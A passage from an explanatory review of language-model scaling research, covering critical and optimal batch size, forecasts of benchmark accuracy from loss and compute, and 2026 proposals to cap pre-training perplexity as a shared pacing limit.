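where S_min and D_min are the fewest steps and the least data that could reach it. This is the same curve, with S_min = a and D_min = b. Their critical batch size is D_min/S_min, at which a run uses twice the minimum data. For the 302-million-parameter model, that is 5,433 sequences, nearly four times the figure under the 20% rule. Published values are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

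Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, used the 2018 definition in a larger study at the chip company Cerebras. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they lowered the learning rate to zero in every run and went up to 1,280 tokens per parameter, and they trained on a different dataset. They too found that the critical batch size follows a power law in the amount of data and does not depend on model size. This is the best independent support for the main result. Bergsma and colleagues concluded from it that a small model trained on a lot of data can be the best choice when time is short, because its steps are fast and the extra data allows larger batches.

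Measuring the whole curve takes many training runs, so McCandlish and colleagues also proposed a shortcut, the gradient noise scale. A gradient describes how the loss on some text would change with each parameter, and the optimizer uses it to update the model. The noise scale is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. When the gradient varies widely across examples, averaging over more of them helps, so the useful batch is larger. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, not Adam, and a loss that curves equally in every direction.

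Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, tested this shortcut on the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude. Their own method continues training from a saved checkpoint in several branches. Each branch multiplies the batch size by a different factor and the learning rate by the square root of that factor. After 2 billion tokens, they take the largest batch whose loss is within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller batch. For both models, this batch size started near zero, rose quickly during training and levelled off around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens.

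That figure can't be compared directly with the forecasts of Zhang and colleagues, whose law gives about 6 million tokens for a run of 600 billion. It is the largest batch that is safe at a particular moment, while their law gives the best fixed batch for a whole run, including the early part when only small batches work well. The two methods also use different tolerances. Late in a long run, 2 billion tokens lower the loss by well under 0.001, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula, so a large batch could make no progress in the test and still pass, as long as the switch did not raise the loss.

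Merrill and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 608 billion tokens, doubling the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 documents after 168 billion tokens and to 4,096 after 503 billion. After a final stage of 50 billion tokens, this run had used 43% fewer steps than one with a constant batch of 1,024 and had a slightly lower loss (2.543 against 2.549). A third run, with a constant batch of 4,096, used 75% fewer steps and finished with a loss of 2.551. It also had the highest loss of the three on the correct answers to benchmark questions.

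The levelling-off matters for longer runs. Merrill and colleagues show that if the best fixed batch is the average of the local values over a run, square-root growth during training would lead to a square-root law for whole runs, and logarithmic growth to a logarithmic law. They doubt that the pattern they measured produces the square-root law. If the useful batch stopped growing at 16.8 million tokens, four times the data would eventually take four times as many steps, not 2.1 times. The hypothetical run of 10²⁸ FLOPs would then have 0.7 seconds per step instead of 3.2. Settling this would take fixed-batch experiments on far more than 25 billion tokens.

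### Raising the batch size during training

Kakade's group has its own method for increasing the batch size during a run. *Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) starts from an ordinary schedule that lowers the learning rate. Wherever that schedule would halve the rate, Seesaw divides it by √2 and doubles the batch size. With plain gradient descent, two steps at half the learning rate have nearly the same effect as one step at the full rate on twice the data, so doubling the batch size could replace the cut. Adam, however, divides each update by the typical size of the gradient. When noise makes up most of the gradient, doubling the batch size shrinks the gradient's typical size by a factor of √2, which makes the updates larger, so the learning rate still has to fall by the same factor.

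Seesaw can save at most 1 − 2/π, or about 36%, of the steps in a cosine schedule. Models of 150 million to 600 million parameters came close to that with almost no change in loss. At a batch of 512 sequences, for example, the largest model reached a loss of 2.694 with Seesaw and 2.699 with the cosine schedule. The group used its 2024 results to help choose the starting batches. When the starting batch was well above the critical size, Seesaw did worse than the cosine schedule, and the gap widened as the batch grew. The method assumes that noise dominates the gradient, which is no longer true in such large batches.

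Meterez and colleagues also argue that the approach of Merrill and colleagues, which multiplies the learning rate by √2 each time the batch size doubles, will eventually make training unstable. The OLMo run does not test that prediction because it doubled the batch size only twice and applied the increases to a learning rate schedule that was already falling.

Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, asked how the batch should vary to give the lowest loss when the number of steps and the amount of data are both fixed. They conclude that it should rise throughout training if the learning rate is constant, stay the same if the rate falls in a straight line, and shrink towards the end of a cosine schedule. They report gains in compute efficiency of 6% to 15%, with tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Seesaw gives the opposite advice for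 a cosine schedule because it aims to reduce the number of steps, which this paper holds fixed.

### The best batch size

In experiments with Adam, the smallest batch does not always need the least data, although the 2018 formula implies that it does. When Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on a fixed amount of data, the loss was 2.579 with 63 sequences per batch, 2.563 with 252 and 2.592 with 1,008. Several papers from 2026 therefore look for the batch size that gives the lowest loss, which is normally smaller than the critical batch size.

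In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied schedules that hold the learning rate constant for most of the run. Small batches were ahead at first, but larger ones overtook them as the loss fell. The team concludes that critical batch size has no meaning in this phase, and replaces it with the smallest batch that can reach a given loss and the batch that reaches it with the least data, both of which grow during training. This objection to critical batch size applies less to Zhang and colleagues' work, which also used a constant learning rate but averaged the parameters, removing much of the noise that holds small batches back. Zhou and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every batch size, which probably disadvantaged small batches further.

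Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, builds batch size into the scaling law itself by replacing the data term with two terms, one for the batch size in tokens, M, and one for the number of steps, K:

L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

Since D = MK, the best batch grows as D^(γ/(β+γ)). The fit puts this exponent at 0.566, while earlier estimates for the best batch size range from 0.383 to 0.688. With four times as much data, the lowest of these exponents implies 2.4 times as many steps, and the highest implies 1.5 times as many. The formula also reproduces the three comparisons of Zhang and colleagues, but this is weak confirmation because its form already makes the best batch independent of model size. In practice, choosing the exact batch size matters less than the range of exponents suggests, since Schaipp estimates that batch sizes spanning a factor of about four waste no more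 than 5% of compute.

All these laws assume that the model sees each piece of text once. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models repeatedly on the same 1 billion tokens and found that the best batch was only about 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the lowest loss was 2.977 with that batch size and 3.124 with 512 sequences, probably because the noise in small batches discourages memorisation. However, small batches make training very slow. Min extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of unique text could need more than 20 years of training to get close to its best loss. Shorter deadlines favour larger batches, but a smaller batch on fewer chips sometimes reached a lower loss in the same time.

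## Forecasting benchmark performance from compute and loss

The forecasts so far cover loss and training time, but people who use a model care more about whether its answers are right. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, which is harder to predict than loss.

### From loss to accuracy

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried to predict a model's error rate, which is 1 minus its accuracy. They kept the shifted power law but put the error rate in place of the second loss:

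error = K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + M

M is the error that would remain if the training loss fell to E₀. The average error over seven benchmarks followed this curve fairly well. The curve overestimated the error on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge individually.

A power law fits poorly at high training loss because models can guess. On questions with four options, a model that has learned nothing gets about 75% wrong, and a higher training loss hardly makes it worse. But the error predicted by a power law keeps rising with training loss, passing 75% and eventually 100%. The misfit was even clearer on MMLU.

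The group's repair adds a fourth fitted parameter, c, for the error rate of a model that guesses. If p is the power law's prediction, the new prediction is a soft minimum of c and p:

error = −(1/α) ln(e^(−αc) + e^(−αp)), with α = 10.

The printed formula is missing a factor of 1/α. Without it, a guessing error of 0.75 would come out as 7.5. With c at 0.75, a power-law prediction of 2 becomes 0.75, a prediction of 0.9 becomes 0.73, and a prediction of 0.3 stays at 0.30. The curve is therefore flat for weak models and follows the power law for strong ones. The adjustment helped on HellaSwag and MMLU but may have biased the fits on two other benchmarks, and the group was not certain the formula was right.

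Accuracy also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. Suppose it gives the correct answer 10% and the most likely wrong answer 25%. If training raises the correct answer to 20%, the loss on it falls from 2.30 to 1.61, but the model still chooses wrongly. A further rise to 26% makes it choose correctly. Accuracy on a benchmark full of such questions can stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rise quickly, which researchers call emergence. Brandfonbrener, Kakade and their colleagues cite earlier work that attributes apparent emergence to hard metrics such as accuracy, and they conclude that loss on downstream tasks is predictable and shows no emergent properties. Their conclusion concerns loss on multiple-choice tests, though, and a sudden rise in accuracy still matters to anyone relying on the answers.

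In the appendix, the group also plotted error against training loss and got a different curve for each training dataset. But when it plotted error against loss on the correct answer, models from all six datasets fell roughly on one curve. A model trained on code and a model trained on web text therefore make about the same number of mistakes on a benchmark if they have the same loss on its correct answers. The group suggests that training data affects accuracy only through this loss, with possible exceptions among weak models. The evidence is a correlation, and the group found no reliable formula for the shared curve, but this pattern justifies using loss on the correct answer as a stand-in for accuracy.

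### The score a compute budget can reach

*Prescriptive Scaling*, the group's 2026 paper, uses pre-training compute, not loss, to predict the benchmark score a developer can expect to reach after post-training. Zhang and colleagues took results for about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and evaluated over 2,000 more themselves. Many of these models are variants of the same base model, so the data contain far fewer distinct compute budgets than models. In the tests over time, for example, more than 600 leaderboard entries came from Llama-3-8B.

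For each benchmark, the group fitted an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

q(z) = y₀ + H/(1 + e^(−(a + bz))), with z = log₁₀ C.

C is the pre-training compute of the base model, y₀ is the score the curve approaches at very low compute, and y₀ + H is the ceiling it approaches at very high compute. The constants a and b set where the rise happens and how steep it is. Because b can't be negative, the curve never falls.

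The group wanted 98% of models to lie on or below the curve, so it fitted the curve with a penalty that is heavier for models above it. A model 0.10 above the curve adds 0.098 to the penalty, while a model 0.10 below adds only 0.002. Because the first amount is 49 times the second, the total penalty is smallest when 49 times as many models lie below the curve as above it, which puts 98% of them below.

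The highest score at each budget would have been simpler to use, but it tends to rise as people submit more models, even if the models are no better. A single unusual model can also distort it. One variant of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.48 on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics questions, while the next-best variant of the same base model scored 0.08. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they note that isolated spikes can come from overfitting to a benchmark or from leaked test questions.

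These are the estimated boundaries at 10²⁴ FLOPs:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score that 98% of models do not exceed |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 0.83 |
| BBH | A mixture of hard reasoning tasks | 0.70 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 0.56 |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult competition mathematics | 0.54 |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 0.54 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.42 |

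With 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁴ FLOPs would train a model with about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. The 0.54 on MATH Level 5 means that, according to the fitted curve, about one in fifty models built on that much pre-training compute would score above 54%. An average model would score lower. A developer who uses the same amount of compute has no guarantee of reaching 54%, since the figure describes the best results others have achieved with their own data and post-training. Zhang and colleagues explicitly do not claim that compute alone drives performance. They present the method as an aid to budgeting and monitoring progress. They take no position on AI risk in the paper, so it does not show Kakade's views on that subject.

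### Testing the boundary on later models

The group tested whether the boundaries hold over time by dividing the leaderboard models into four periods: up to June 2024, then three successive quarters ending in March 2025. It fitted a curve to each period and tested it on the next one. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models on or below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

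That margin is less demanding than it sounds, because a curve drawn at a perfect score would have every model on or below it and still miss the target by only two points. The lopsided penalty is a better check because it also counts the distance between the models and the curve. Averaged over all benchmarks and periods, the sigmoid's penalty on new models was 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute. Compute therefore helps predict the boundary, but much of the boundary's apparent stability would remain if the prediction ignored compute.

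The tests also covered only compute budgets within the range of the earlier models, so they measure how well a boundary carries over to the next quarter's models, but not how well it holds at larger budgets. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' tests extrapolated to 20 times more compute, but used the same training recipe throughout.

The MATH Level 5 boundary was less stable than the others. More new models than expected beat the old boundary, especially in the first test, and the IFEval boundary drifted in the same way, but less. The newly evaluated models, released as late as March 2026, mostly stayed under the leaderboard boundaries except on MATH Level 5. Post-training helps most on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, models with only pre-training already come close to the boundary.

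A separate fit used model size and release date instead of compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 0.03 at the start of the data to 0.94 at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro. Better post-training is one likely reason for the difference, but this fit does not account for the number of training tokens, so some of the gain may come from training small models for longer. At 13 billion parameters, 12.8 trillion tokens would bring the compute to 10²⁴ FLOPs. The 0.54 in the table comes from a single curve fitted without dividing the models by date, and the 0.94 suggests that this curve is a poor guide to what recent models can do in mathematics.

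Compute also predicted some abilities better than others in public data on leading commercial models. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose clearly with compute, while scores on MATH Level 5 did not. The group also reduced the six leaderboard benchmarks to three underlying factors, which together explained about 95% of the variation between models. Only the first factor rose clearly with compute.

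### The dispute over individual benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues predict an upper limit for a mixed population of models, but developers usually want to predict how one planned model will score on one benchmark. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Performance improved smoothly enough to follow a simple function of loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend.

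Even the text used to measure loss could change how training datasets compared. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the web-text collection C4 looked better or worse than models trained on another collection, RedPajama, depending on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or code. This fits the finding that each training dataset has its own curve from training loss to error.

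Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that appear in two studies, and three of them scaled differently in each. Performance on CommonsenseQA, for instance, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from how people run the experiments, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may overcome it.

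Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. The team, at Apple, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and predicted accuracy directly from compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and the team fits A and α separately for each benchmark. Suppose that ten times the compute halves −ln Q. A score of 6% then rises to 25%, and further tenfold increases raise it to 50%, 71% and 84%. The formula therefore gives the S-shape that many benchmarks show, with gains that are small at first, largest in the middle and small again near the top.

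The team fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and used it to predict accuracy for runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The largest average error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Two methods that first predicted loss from compute and then accuracy from loss had relative errors more than three times as large as the direct formula's. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors in the first step growing in the second. Turning a loss-to-loss forecast into an accuracy forecast could run into the same problem, even though loss and accuracy are closely related.

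The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues used well-known benchmarks, one training recipe and, in the main tests, one mixture of data. They also left out of the fits any run that scored less than five points above chance, which removes the region where the power law of Brandfonbrener and colleagues failed. When they trained models on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Lourie and colleagues studied a much broader collection of tasks, including many on which small models show no useful signal. A developer can reasonably forecast a familiar benchmark a few times beyond existing runs if the recipe stays fixed and the models already score above chance. For an arbitrary new task, the 39% is a better guide to the odds that a forecast will work.

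Poor tuning may explain some failed forecasts. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), Lourie and a partly different team fitted scaling laws for loss to models with as few as 4 million parameters. When they tried four combinations of training settings per model size, they could see no law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They argue that forecasts of benchmark scores face the same difficulties and additional ones. Their more recent work still cites the 39% figure and notes that choosing the metric carefully removes only some of the irregularity.

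### What pre-training measures leave out

All these forecasts start from pre-training, and late in 2026 two leading developers published data showing how much this approach can miss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it carries the same information. Pachocki released OpenAI's losses for models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

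Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. He points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives these figures for OpenAI models:

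| Model | Pre-training loss (approximate) | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it scores below o1 and o3. A curve from loss to capability fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would have predicted far too low a score for o3.

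Improvement also appears to have sped up at different times on the two measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, at about the time that reasoning models and reinforcement learning became prominent. The decline in OpenAI's loss did not speed up until early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until then, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A forecast that extended the earlier trend in loss would have missed both changes.

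Compute has a similar weakness as a predictor, because better algorithms improve performance for the same number of operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs would match one trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs two years earlier.

This estimate is compatible with the stable boundaries that Zhang and colleagues found from one quarter to the next, because sixfold a year is only about 1.6-fold in three months, a small shift on a logarithmic scale. The estimate is harder to reconcile with the newer models that stayed under the old boundaries up to a year later. Better algorithms may improve scores on knowledge tests less than on mathematics tests, or they may have helped the open-weight models in that sample less than the leading commercial ones.

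Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but wrote, "I don't know what those capabilities will be."

Lorica reports that Anthropic objects to such a cap on pre-training because it would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but prefer other ways of slowing development, partly because developers could game the measure. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so its models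 have a lower loss per token and would look closer to any shared limit.
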